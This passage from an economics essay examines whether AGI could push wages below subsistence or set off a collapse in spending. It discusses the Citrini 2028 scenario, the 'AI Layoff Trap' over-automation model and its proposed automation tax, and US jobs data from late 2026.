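Some economists reply that people will always have work because of Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage: two producers can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does best relative to its other options. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026) makes the strongest case. If a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 in engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in an appointment, then using the compute for the appointment gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000. The human should therefore see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

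The example holds only while compute is scarce enough to be worth more in engineering than in the clinic. As compute grows, it goes to less valuable engineering, until another unit is worth no more there than in the clinic. By Restrepo's rule, the human appointment is then worth a fifth of a unit of compute. If a unit earns $1,000, the doctor can earn $200, and if it earns $100, she can earn $20. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialize. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

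Noahpinion answers that a richer society would keep finding better uses for AI, so the value of compute would rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, that value settles at a constant. It keeps rising in his extension, where AI also does scientific research and better technology makes both compute and human work more productive. How well people would be paid therefore depends on technological progress, which the theory of comparative advantage does not cover.

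Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that a person can have a comparative advantage in something and still earn too little to buy food. In the poor farming economies of the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the survivors' labour became scarcer. With AGI, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of keeping a person alive. Food would also become more expensive if data centres could make more profit from land and electricity than farms could.

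Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are personal guesses, and he thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. He adds that people need not starve, since they could live on dividends, public payments or charity. The Noahpinion essay acknowledges the danger that AI could compete with people for energy and land, and the reposted version calls for limits on data centres. The essay's optimistic conclusion depends on some constraint that limits AI but not people.

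### People and horses

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief compared workers to horses, which also had a comparative advantage. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. By 1960 there were 3 million. An article for the World Economic Forum (2015) explains that an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care, the equivalent of a wage below subsistence.

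Leontief wrote when US unemployment was above 10 percent, and he believed that each business cycle was leaving it higher than the last. Conversable Economist (2016) notes that it has since fallen to 5.5 percent or less several times. This counts against his timing, but it doesn't test his comparison of workers to horses, because machines in those years could do only some of the work humans do.

Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) takes the comparison between workers and horses to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. For that to happen, no spending could pay for human work at any stage, from growing coffee to serving it. Suppose instead that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely, and that workers receive 30 percent of what people spend on the remaining 15 percent, which includes things like elder care and live performance. The labour share would then be 4.5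 percent.

Workers could be worse off even if the labour share of income stayed above zero, just as tractors displaced horses from farm work even though 3 million horses remained. If the labour share fell from 60 to 4.5 percent, output would have to grow more than 13-fold for total pay to stay the same. Output could grow that much over decades of very rapid growth, but hardly within a few years.

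If AI can do all human work, wages and jobs will depend largely on whether people still want things made or done by other people. Economic Forces describes experiments, cited by Alex Imas, in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a person had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. The economist Philip Trammell expects such preferences to matter less as AI invents more alternatives. He compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the US soda market and has less than a fifth now that there are so many other drinks. The experiments measure what people want today, so they cannot rule out such a change.

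The comparison between workers and horses is weakest on politics. As Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out, people, unlike horses, can own machines, vote for a share of what is produced, and revolt. Their living standards therefore need not fall with the value of their work. The possibility of revolt also means that a society could not abandon workers whose labor it no longer needed and remain peaceful.

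### Poverty with full employment

In both models anyone who wants a job can have one, but the pay might not cover the rent. In a real economy, minimum wages and the difficulty of changing occupation would leave some people unemployed instead of working for low pay, and others would leave the labour force.

The second premise of the argument for collapse, that the economy fails to reabsorb displaced workers, should therefore also cover the case where they all find new jobs but at wages that leave them poor. The unemployment rate would not show this. The third premise becomes weaker, because total income keeps growing and only the people who receive it change, but a government that relies on taxing wages would still lose much of its revenue.

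Support for workers would be easy to afford. In the last row of the table for Restrepo's model, a payment worth 1 percent of output would double every worker's income. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. It is less certain that governments would do so. He observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that after AGI nobody would miss them, so a strike would put little pressure on anyone.

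## Whether layoffs could set off a collapse in spending

Restrepo's model of AGI and Korinek and colleagues' model of the years to 2030 both assume that somebody buys everything the economy can produce. If laid-off workers stop spending and nobody spends in their place, firms lose sales and cut more jobs, and unemployment could rise well beyond what those models predict. Such a slump is the most familiar form of premise 3.

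### The Citrini scenario

The fullest account of how layoffs might set off a collapse in spending is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research (2026) published online on 22 February. James van Geelen, who runs this small investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah, an investor and AI entrepreneur, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from a peak in October 2026. They call this "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface and add in the closing lines that some of it certainly won't happen.

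The crisis starts with a loop:

1. AI improves, and companies lay off office workers.
2. Those workers spend less, as do colleagues who fear they will be next.
3. Companies that sell to them lose revenue and profit.
4. To protect their profits, these companies replace more of their own workers with AI.

In one imagined episode, the software company ServiceNow, which charges per user, loses 15 percent of its licences at firms that have cut 15 percent of their staff. It then cuts its own workforce by 15 percent and spends the savings on AI. Weak sales don't slow spending on AI, because the money comes out of the wage bill. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, so its total costs fall.

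Displaced professionals take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers. Many of these professionals live off savings for two or three quarters, so the damage appears late in official data.

Citrini expects a large fall in spending because the layoffs hit well-paid people. In its memo, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending (spending on things other than necessities). Citrini assumes that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if 2 percent of these workers stopped all such spending, total discretionary spending would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest would have to come from better-paid workers losing their jobs first, or from people who still have jobs spending less out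 of fear. Fear could well have that effect in a panic, but Citrini assumes this rather than showing it.

The Dow Jones share index fell by about 800 points the day after the memo appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a piece of fiction had helped to push the market down, perhaps for the first time. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He thought the memo may have contributed to the fall, but investors were also nervous about new tariffs and a possible war with Iran. The Economist's *The Citrini effect* (2026) called the memo's economics "shaky".

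### From software loans to mortgages

In the memo, layoffs lead to a financial crisis through private credit, meaning loans to companies from investment funds rather than banks. The market grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion by 2026. Funds lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In the memo, AI makes it easy for those customers to build their own software or bargain for a discount, and borrowers start to default in 2027. The largest default is on a real $5 billion loan to Zendesk, which makes customer-service software. Its lenders then value the loan at 58 cents on the dollar.

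Private credit funds can usually wait out losses because their investors have committed money for years. But several fund managers have bought life insurers and invested policyholders' savings in these loans. In the memo, regulators require insurers to hold more capital against these loans. The insurers must then raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and a crash follows in November 2027.

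The direct losses would be modest. In the memo, large lenders report that software makes up 7 to 13 percent of their assets. If software made up 13 percent of all private credit, and those loans lost the same share of their value as the Zendesk loan, the losses would total about $137 billion, less than half a percent of US GDP. A recession would therefore require the forced sales as well.

Private credit was already under some strain in 2026. Bloomberg's *Big Short’s Moses Says Private Credit Retail Push Echoes 2008* (2026) reported a surge in withdrawals from funds that pool direct loans, amid concerns about lending standards. In April Citi (2026) put the default rate in the mid-4 percent range and expected it to reach 7 percent. This strain makes the financial part of the memo more plausible, but it is not evidence that AI layoffs have started the loop.

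Mortgages are a much larger risk, at about $13 trillion, or roughly 40 percent of GDP. Lenders assume that borrowers will keep earning about what they earn now, usually for 30 years. Before 2008, they lent to many people who could never afford the loans. The borrowers in Citrini's scenario have excellent credit and put 20 percent down, but then AI reduces their incomes.

In the memo, house prices have fallen 11 percent in San Francisco and 9 percent in Seattle by June 2028, though missed payments remain well below 2008 levels. A borrower who put down 20 percent could still sell after an 11 percent fall and repay the loan. Mass defaults would require prices to fall further, which could happen if many professionals in the same city had to sell at once. Citrini says a full mortgage crisis could still follow, and expects it would bring the total fall in share prices to about 57 percent, as in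 the 2008 crisis.

### Where the lost wages go

Every dollar a customer spends becomes income for somebody, who can spend it again. Economists call this the circular flow of income. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Larry Kotlikoff raises the possibility that job losses could break this flow. He also cites Jean-Baptiste Say, the French economist who argued in 1803 that producing goods generates the income to buy them.

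In Citrini's own example, the company pays $30 million less in wages. It pays $15 million of the savings to AI suppliers, who spend it on chips, electricity and their own staff. The other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a reply from Citadel Securities two days after the memo, Frank Flight (2026) argues that owners can reinvest or spend their profits, and governments can tax them. Total demand therefore stays depressed only if investment dries up and redistribution keeps failing.

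This reply is correct but incomplete, because the new recipients may spend less than the workers would have. If workers would have spent 90 cents of each lost dollar and the recipients spend 60 cents, spending falls by $9 million instead of $27 million. Flight accepts that owners spend less of each extra dollar. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) estimated that the poorest fifth of US households saved less than 5 percent of their income, while the top 5 percent saved more than 40 percent. The two groups differed less in how much of an extra dollar they saved.

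The memo instead relies on the fact that the top 10 percent of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. But that group includes shareholders who gain from AI as well as professionals who lose their jobs. Well-paid professionals also save much of their income, so spending falls less when a dollar moves to a shareholder from a lawyer than when it moves from a cleaner. White-collar layoffs may therefore reduce demand less per dollar of lost wages than factory layoffs do.

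Investment can make up for some of the lost consumption. Flight put spending on AI data centres and equipment at $650 billion a year, about 2 percent of GDP. Consumption is about 70 percent of GDP, so a 3 percent fall would remove 2.1 percent of GDP, and AI investment would have to double to fill the gap. Investment could therefore offset a mild fall in consumption but is unlikely to offset a collapse.

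### How far the loop could run

Citrini describes "a feedback loop with no natural brake". Whether the loop has a brake depends on how much spending each dollar of lost spending goes on to destroy. Call that amount k. Then

total fall in spending = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

A first fall of $9 billion grows to $18 billion and stops if k is 0.5, or to $45 billion if k is 0.8. The loop runs without limit only if k is 1 or more. People who lose income usually draw on savings and pay less tax, and some of what they stop buying comes from abroad, so k is normally well below 1. Step 4 of the loop raises k, as would falling house prices and a shortage of credit. But a company that can save money by replacing workers has a reason to do so even when sales are good, so weak sales mostly bring forward layoffs that were coming anyway.

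In the memo, the crisis keeps getting worse mainly because AI keeps improving and each improvement causes new layoffs. These are separate shocks, and the economy could recover from each if enough time passed before the next, so the speed of adoption matters more than the loop between layoffs and spending.

### Ghost GDP

Citrini uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that official statistics count but whose earnings never reach ordinary households and shops. The memo's example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 Manhattan office workers but doesn't replace their spending in shops.

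Output that nobody buys cannot keep GDP growing. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that GDP measures what people buy and sell, at market prices. The chips in North Dakota add only what customers pay for their services, which could be far less than the old salaries. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so it can rise only if at least one of them rises. Flight concludes that measured output cannot boom while total demand collapses. Guy Berger makes a similar point in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), writing that people who forecast both very rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra output would be for.

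This is a good objection to the phrase, but much of the scenario is still possible. GDP could rise while most households got poorer, if companies were building data centres and shareholders were spending freely. "Ghost GDP" would then be a dramatic name for a falling labour share, which in the memo drops from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. Tax revenue would also be lower, and federal receipts in the memo run 12 percent below earlier projections.

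The accounting is also consistent with an ordinary recession, and the memo describes one in which real GDP shrinks from about the start of 2027. Productivity can rise even in a recession. If falling sales reduce output by 2 percent and employers cut working hours by 6 percent, output per hour rises by about 4 percent. The memo is wrong to later describe the output as "still there", because by then much of it would have gone unsold and firms would have stopped producing it.

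### Lower prices

Krugman argues that when AI raises productivity, it also lowers prices, so people who keep their jobs can buy more. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession, and he can't think of any technology that caused an economic crisis by disrupting an industry. The boom in technology shares in the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

The memo counts the income that middlemen lose but mostly leaves out what their customers save. In its account, AI agents cut the commission on the buyer's side of a house sale from at least 2.5 percent to under 1 percent. On a $500,000 house, that saves at least $7,500, which the buyer or seller can spend on something else.

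Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which prices fall so fast that people might prefer to hold on to their money. The economist Tyler Cowen answers there that AI would also create remarkable new goods that people would want at once. This is plausible for people with money, but anyone who has lost their income would have little to spend on those goods.

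Falling prices also make existing debts harder to repay. Suppose prices and wages both fall by 10 percent. A household that earned $10,000 a month now earns $9,000, but its $3,000 mortgage payment doesn't change, so the payment takes a third of its income instead of 30 percent. Lower prices therefore help workers without debts much more than they help the mortgaged professionals in Citrini's scenario.

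### Rate cuts and public spending

In a normal recession, the central bank cuts interest rates so that people and firms borrow and spend more. Citrini argues that this would fail because a $200-a-month AI agent would still do the work of a product manager paid $180,000. But a rate cut can restore total spending without restoring the manager's old job, because cheaper loans encourage people to build houses and buy cars, which creates other jobs. The manager might struggle to get one of them, as displaced workers do in Korinek and colleagues' model, but the difficulty would be changing occupation rather than a shortage of demand.

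Luca Fornaro, an economist at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, models a slump that starts because AI takes income from workers, who spend most of what they earn. Looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom, but it faces two obstacles. At first, AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, so the central bank may hesitate to cut interest rates. Flight likewise expected the data-centre boom to push up inflation in the near term. Later, weak demand lowers the interest rate the economy needs, possibly below zero, and central banks can't cut far below zero because people would hold cash instead. If prices are falling by 3 percent a year, even a loan at zero interest costs the borrower 3 percent a year in real terms.

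The United States reached this limit in December 2008, when the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to near zero. The rate stayed there for seven years, and unemployment did not return to 5 percent until late 2015. Monetary policy can slow a fall in spending, but it can lose its effect in a severe slump.

Governments can then spend directly. Capital Economics, a research firm, accepts that demand could fall if a few technology companies saved huge profits, but points out that governments could tax those profits and spend the money. It cites the pandemic as proof that governments can act on a large scale, and US unemployment did fall quickly then. Citrini replies that pandemic aid was plainly temporary, while displaced workers might need support indefinitely, and it imagines Congress quarrelling while the crisis grows. Such a delay would be a political failure, since there is no economic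 obstacle to a government replacing the lost spending.

### How soon it could happen

Flight also cites survey data showing that the share of people using AI daily at work was fairly steady, and an 11 percent rise in job postings for software engineers over a year. That evidence dates from February, before the latest AI agents. But in October Berger still thought AI's average effect on the labour market was very small, and software developers' share of US employment had risen over the past year. He expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, though it may come suddenly in some occupations.

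The slow start makes Citrini's dates hard to believe. Unemployment in the memo passes 10 percent by mid-2028, while even Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario takes until the start of 2030 to reach 11.9 percent. Their model leaves out the fall in spending that Citrini adds, but its extreme scenario already requires adoption to speed up enormously. If adoption did speed up that much, today's slow pace would not guarantee that demand would hold up.

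### How the replies could fail together

The replies are weaker together than they look individually, because a single crisis could undermine several of them. In an episode of the podcast Empiricrafting, the economist Alex Imas and the hosts discuss the conditions for a collapse in demand: people differ in how much of an extra dollar they spend, the rich have most of what they want, and interest rates are stuck at zero. Imas explains in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that automation would move income from workers who want to buy more to owners who don't. Normally the owners' savings would push interest rates down until someone borrowed and spent the money, but this adjustment stops when rates reach zero.

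Owners might also cut their spending just as workers lose their wages. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the boom in share prices has supported US spending more than AI investment has, and calls the boom an even more fragile base. If share prices fell 38 percent, the owners who were expected to spend the money that once went to wages would feel poorer too.

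A loss of income reduces spending more when households are in debt. Krugman accepts that AI could cause a recession if the people who lose from it owe so much that they must cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, though he sees no evidence of this. For example, suppose two households each take home $10,000 a month and spend $5,000. One pays $4,000 on debts and saves $1,000, while the other has no debts and saves $5,000. If both lose $3,000 of monthly income, the second can keep spending as before, but the first must cut its spending by $2,000 unless it has savings to draw on.

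The last housing crash followed this pattern. *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (Mian, Rao and Sufi, 2013) compared parts of the United States where house prices fell by different amounts between 2006 and 2009. On average, households cut their spending by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lost, and by more in poorer and more indebted areas.

Professionals today are in some respects less vulnerable than the borrowers of 2008. US household debt has fallen from nearly 100 percent of GDP in 2008 to around 70 percent in the mid-2020s, and prime borrowers usually have savings and substantial home equity. But lenders assume that borrowers' financial troubles will be mostly unrelated, and that assumption would fail if a technology reduced the pay of lawyers, programmers and accountants at the same time.

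### A deep recession or a permanent shortage of demand

The argument that layoffs could cause a deep recession holds up against the replies. It requires fast layoffs, indebted workers and a slow government response, which could all happen at once. A permanent shortage of demand is much less likely. Owners would have to keep saving their growing profits for decades without finding anything to buy or build, and they would have little reason to keep expanding production for customers who couldn't pay. Governments would also have to leave the shortage unaddressed even though they could borrow at almost no interest. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* identifies the same weak assumption when it describes an AI sector that destroys jobs without "buying anything outside the sector".

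Japan has come closest to a lasting shortage of spending. Its central bank first cut interest rates to about zero in 1999 and kept them near zero for most of the next 25 years, yet unemployment never rose much above 5.5 percent.

A temporary slump could still do serious damage, because it would add to any harm AI had already done. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario ends with unemployment at 4.6 percent, about where it stood in 2007. The crisis that followed raised it by about 5 percentage points within three years. A slump of that size could therefore bring unemployment close to 10 percent, even if AI were much less powerful than the extreme scenario assumes. Many of the people laid off would suffer the larger, longer-lasting earnings losses that Davis and von Wachter found among workers displaced in weak economies.

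## Why competing firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Gerry Tsoukalas, who studies information systems at Boston University, argues that competing companies would lay off workers even if they foresaw a collapse in spending. A company keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker, while most of the spending that the worker cuts would have gone to other companies. The loss of sales that one company's layoffs impose on others is called a demand externality. If the argument is right, a chain of layoffs like the one in the Citrini scenario could happen even if managers were not short-sighted.

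### The rate each firm chooses

The model describes a sector with N identical firms that share its sales equally. Either a person or AI can do each task, and three more quantities determine how many tasks a firm automates:

- The saving per task, s, is the wage w minus the cost of AI, c.
- The demand lost per automated task is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. Here η is the share of lost pay that a displaced worker recovers, through a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's products.
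- The integration cost, k, measures how quickly it gets harder to fit AI into the business. A firm starts with the easiest tasks, and once it has automated a share α of them, the next one costs kα to integrate.

Suppose a task costs $1 in wages or 30 cents in AI, so automating it saves a firm 70 cents. If displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and people spend half their income in the sector, each automated task costs the sector 35 cents in sales. When five firms split those sales equally, the firm that automated the task loses only 7 cents, and its four rivals together lose the other 28.

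If k is $1, a firm keeps automating until the next task costs 63 cents to integrate, which is the 70 cents it saves minus the 7 cents of sales it loses:

rate each firm chooses = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k = 63%

If the five firms decided together, they would count the whole 35 cents:

rate best for all firms together = (s − ℓ) ÷ k = 35%

The gap between the two rates, 35 and 63 percent, is ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k, or 28 percentage points. When every firm automates a share α of its tasks, profit per task changes by (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 compared with no automation. Each firm gains 6.1 cents per task at the lower rate and 2.2 cents at the higher one. Workers' total income, including what the displaced recover, falls by about 25 percent at the lower rate and 44 percent at the higher one. Owners and workers are therefore both worse off at the higher rate.

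| Number of firms | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 35% | 53% | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| Gain in profit per task, in cents | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

With 100 firms, the gain from automation almost disappears. Firms can even end up worse off than before AI arrived. If displaced workers recovered none of their lost pay, five firms would automate 60 percent of tasks, and each would earn 6 cents less per task than if none had automated.

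Knowing this doesn't help a firm, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. The case is clearest when AI costs 70 cents per task and integration is free. Automating a task then saves a firm 30 cents and costs the sector 35. If all five firms automate everything, each loses 5 cents per task compared with no automation. But a firm that held out alone would lose 28 cents, and a firm that automated alone would gain 23. Each firm therefore does better by automating, whether or not its rivals do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

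These inputs are illustrative, so the 28-point gap is not an estimate for any real industry.

### Competition and better AI

A monopolist in this model bears the whole loss of demand and so automates the right amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that over-automation should be worst in fragmented industries, and they suggest looking for it in customer support. That prediction assumes workers spend their wages in the industry that employed them. A call-centre worker rarely buys call-centre services, so her lost spending hurts grocers and landlords by the same amount however many firms her old industry has.

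The externality makes more sense when applied to a whole economy, where each firm is too small to notice its own effect on demand. More competition then widens the gap only slightly, because the gap is already close to its maximum. In the example, the gap is 31.5 points with ten firms and cannot exceed 35.

Better AI widens the gap if it produces more per task than a person does, but not if it is only cheaper. If AI were free, the five firms would automate 93 percent of tasks when 65 percent would be best for them together, which is still 28 points too many. More productive AI widens the gap because a firm that automates more than its rivals can take some of their customers. Suppose AI produces 20 percent more per task than a person, and firms start with sales of $1.20 per task. The five firms then automate about 76 percent of tasks, while the best rate for them together is still 35 percent,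 because their combined sales depend on what customers have to spend. Since all five expand together, none gains market share, and each earns about 2 cents less per task than with no automation.

### Lower prices instead of unsold goods

In the basic version of the model, AI and people produce the same amount per task, so automation doesn't change the sector's output. When customers have less to spend, the price falls until they buy all of that output. If sales start at $1.20 per task, automating 63 percent of tasks lowers the price by about 18 percent.

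The model is a poor description of economic collapse because no goods go unsold and no firm cuts production. It also has no second round of layoffs, since lower sales reduce a firm's profit without giving it a new reason to automate. The model explains why firms might automate once, by more than is good for them as a group. A downward spiral would need other mechanisms, such as firms cutting output when sales fall or lenders stopping lending.

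The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that falling prices would naturally curb a spiral like Citrini's. Prices do fall in the layoff trap, but firms still automate too much, because lower prices let them sell all their output without restoring the lost revenue. However, the result that workers and owners both lose is based on their incomes in dollars, so it leaves out what they and everyone else save from lower prices.

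According to Business Wire's *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap"*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present their model as a possible mechanism behind fears of a "death spiral", without judging whether those fears are justified. They say nobody could detect the effect without far more displacement than has happened so far. Falling profits in industries with mass layoffs would be the sign of it, since a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They expect a model with many sectors to show a larger problem, because layoffs in one sector would reduce spending in all the others.

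### Why a tax works in the model and a basic income does not

The standard remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. Here the tax would be ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 28 cents per automated task. A firm would then save 42 cents per task after tax and lose 7 cents in sales, so it would stop automating at 35 percent.

Firms benefit from the tax only if the government returns the revenue to them. If the government kept it, each firm would end up 3.7 cents per task worse off than with no automation, and would prefer to stay in the trap. If the government returned it in equal lump sums, each firm would gain the full 6.1 cents. The revenue could also pay for retraining. If retraining raised the share of pay that displaced workers recover from 30 to 60 percent, the demand lost per task would fall to 20 cents, the right tax would fall to 16 cents, and firms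 could automate half of all tasks without automating too much. To collect the tax, a government would have to measure how many tasks each firm had automated, and a country that acted alone might drive the work abroad.

Other policies fail to slow layoffs in the model because they don't change how much automation is most profitable. A basic income adds the same amount to sales however many people firms lay off. A 20 percent tax on profits leaves firms with 80 percent of whatever they earn, so the level of automation that earned the most before the tax still does. Both policies could still support people who lose their jobs.

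Each firm has a reason to break a voluntary agreement to limit automation. If four firms hold automation at 35 percent and the fifth returns to 63 percent, the fifth gains 10.0 cents per task and the others gain 4.2 cents each. If all five keep to the agreement, each gains 6.1 cents.

Help aimed at displaced workers does narrow the gap, because it raises η. Wage insurance, for example, tops up a worker's pay in a lower-paid new job. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little, because each would ignore the sales its layoffs created for other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, partly because, like Leicht, they fear that AI could learn the new jobs first.

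The paper's original abstract said that "only" an automation tax could correct the problem. A later version, quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx Keynes and AI*, says that such a tax can. The later wording is more accurate, because a subsidy of 28 cents for each task left to a person would have the same effect on firms' choices, though someone would have to pay for it. The Unpopular Front essay argues that the tax does not go far enough. It compares the trap to Karl Marx's idea that competition forces companies to undermine the system they depend on, and concludes that society should coordinate investment. The model does not support that conclusion, because in it the right price on automation is enough to correct the problem.

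### Owners, wages and central banks

In the basic model, owners buy nothing from the sector, wages are fixed, and no central bank responds to weak demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the first two assumptions.

If owners spend half their profits in the sector, the five firms automate 58 percent of tasks instead of 63. The improvement is small because the last tasks a firm automates add hardly any profit for the owners to spend, while each still removes a full wage. But this version leaves out spending by AI suppliers and the engineers who integrate AI. If they and the owners all spent half their income in the sector, as workers do, automation would not reduce total sales and there would be no trap. The result therefore depends on lost wages going to people who save more of the money or spend more of it elsewhere. Owners do tend to save more than workers, but the whole 35 cents would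 disappear only if nobody who received the money spent any of it in the sector.

Flexible wages also narrow the gap. If the wage for a task fell to 80 cents, the firms would automate 44 percent of tasks, although 22 percent would be best for them at that wage. The gap closes only when the wage is no higher than the cost of AI, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call a "Pyrrhic" solution.

The model's lack of a central bank matters more. If policymakers kept total spending steady, in effect adding 35 cents of demand for every automated task, firms would lose no sales to automation. The best automation rate for them together would then be 70 percent, the rate they would choose anyway. A fixed basic income can't achieve this because it does not grow with layoffs. The argument for the tax is therefore strongest when policymakers cannot stabilize spending, for example because interest rates are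 already near zero.

### A trap that firms could escape together

A central bank also cannot set a separate interest rate for one struggling region. Banerjee and Wang (2026) model such a region in *The Reverse Big Push*, which replies directly to the layoff trap. The firms in their model provide services such as law, accounting and design, and all of them already use AI. Each chooses whether to keep its team of specialists or replace much of it with pay-per-use AI. With the team, the firm does better work and earns more on each sale, but it must pay salaries even when business is slow.

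Suppose a design studio keeps 20 cents more of every dollar of sales with its team than with automation, but the team costs $180,000 more a year. The team pays for itself if sales exceed $900,000. When other local firms keep their staff, who are also customers, the studio sells $1 million and keeps its team. When the others automate, it sells $800,000 and automates too. Either situation can last, although every firm earns more in the first.

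In the layoff trap, a firm automates regardless of what its rivals do. In the reverse big push, it would keep its team if enough other firms kept theirs, so the outcome can depend on what firms expect each other to do. This could allow a different remedy, in which firms that have automated pay into a fund for firms that keep their teams. The fund would cost the public nothing, and the payments could stop once the teams were back. California already has a similar scheme for cars, in which manufacturers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more.

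Banerjee and Wang also find that local ownership can make the trap more likely, because payments for AI leave the region whoever owns the firms. But AI companies and their suppliers spend that money elsewhere, so the model describes something closer to the local damage from Chinese imports than to a national collapse. The model also assumes that a specialist team adds enough quality to earn a higher margin, which becomes less likely as AI improves.

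Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, tests the argument more broadly, using a model in which prices and wages adjust and households save and invest. Everything firms produce is used, so there is no shortage of demand. Automation can still reduce consumption in the long run if a few people own most of the gains and displaced workers get stuck in low-skilled work. Consumption is higher if AI is more productive and ownership is broader. Bayraktar's rough comparison with US data places the economy near the boundary between these outcomes.

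The pessimistic case is a stress test. It assumes, among other things, that automation makes old equipment obsolete so quickly that the capital stock depreciates by more than 18 percent a year instead of 6 percent. Assuming that AI helps people move up into skilled work is enough to make the results much better.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives another reason why firms might automate too much, one that does not depend on lost sales. Displaced workers' pay takes years to recover even partly. They would like to borrow against their future income, but lenders often refuse people who are between jobs.

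Suppose an automation project costs a worker $100 this year and brings her $110 next year. If she could borrow at 3 percent, she would repay $103 and come out ahead. If she can't borrow and has to skip meals or miss rent, even $130 next year might not make up for the loss. Firms compare costs and benefits at the market interest rate, so they ignore how much the early loss hurts her. As a result, the economy automates too fast, even by the standards of a government that does not care about inequality.

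Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to US data, including how wages in different occupations have changed since 1980. In the model, the best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.8 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.2 percent.

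These numbers are modest and are for a much slower transition than Amodei forecasts. Faster displacement would probably leave more people short of money at the same time and strengthen the case for slowing it down. The assumption behind the result also has better support than those behind the layoff trap, since studies find that many people who lose their jobs try to borrow and still have to cut their spending.

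The two models also differ on income support. In the layoff trap, a basic income doesn't change firms' incentives. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, payments that supported displaced workers while their incomes were low would remove the reason for a tax. But giving those workers the same benefit as the tax would cost about $20,000 each, and the total would be far more than the United States has budgeted for its existing programme for workers displaced by trade.

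## What labour market data show by the end of 2026

A collapse in spending and a race to automate would both begin with employers cutting staff or hiring fewer people, and the US government publishes figures on jobs every month. So far these figures show little sign that AI has affected the economy as a whole. There is stronger evidence that it has affected young people looking for a first office job, though economists disagree about how much of their difficulty finding work AI has caused.

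### The November jobs report

The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent and the participation rate 61.8 percent. Rainey reports that the government also lowered its figures for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

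AI is not an obvious cause of the job losses. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs, though AI can do little of their work, and government employment fell by 12,000. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI, and construction added 8,000.

With a shrinking labour force, an economy needs few new jobs to keep the unemployment rate steady. Economists call the job growth that does so the breakeven rate. If the participation rate doesn't change,

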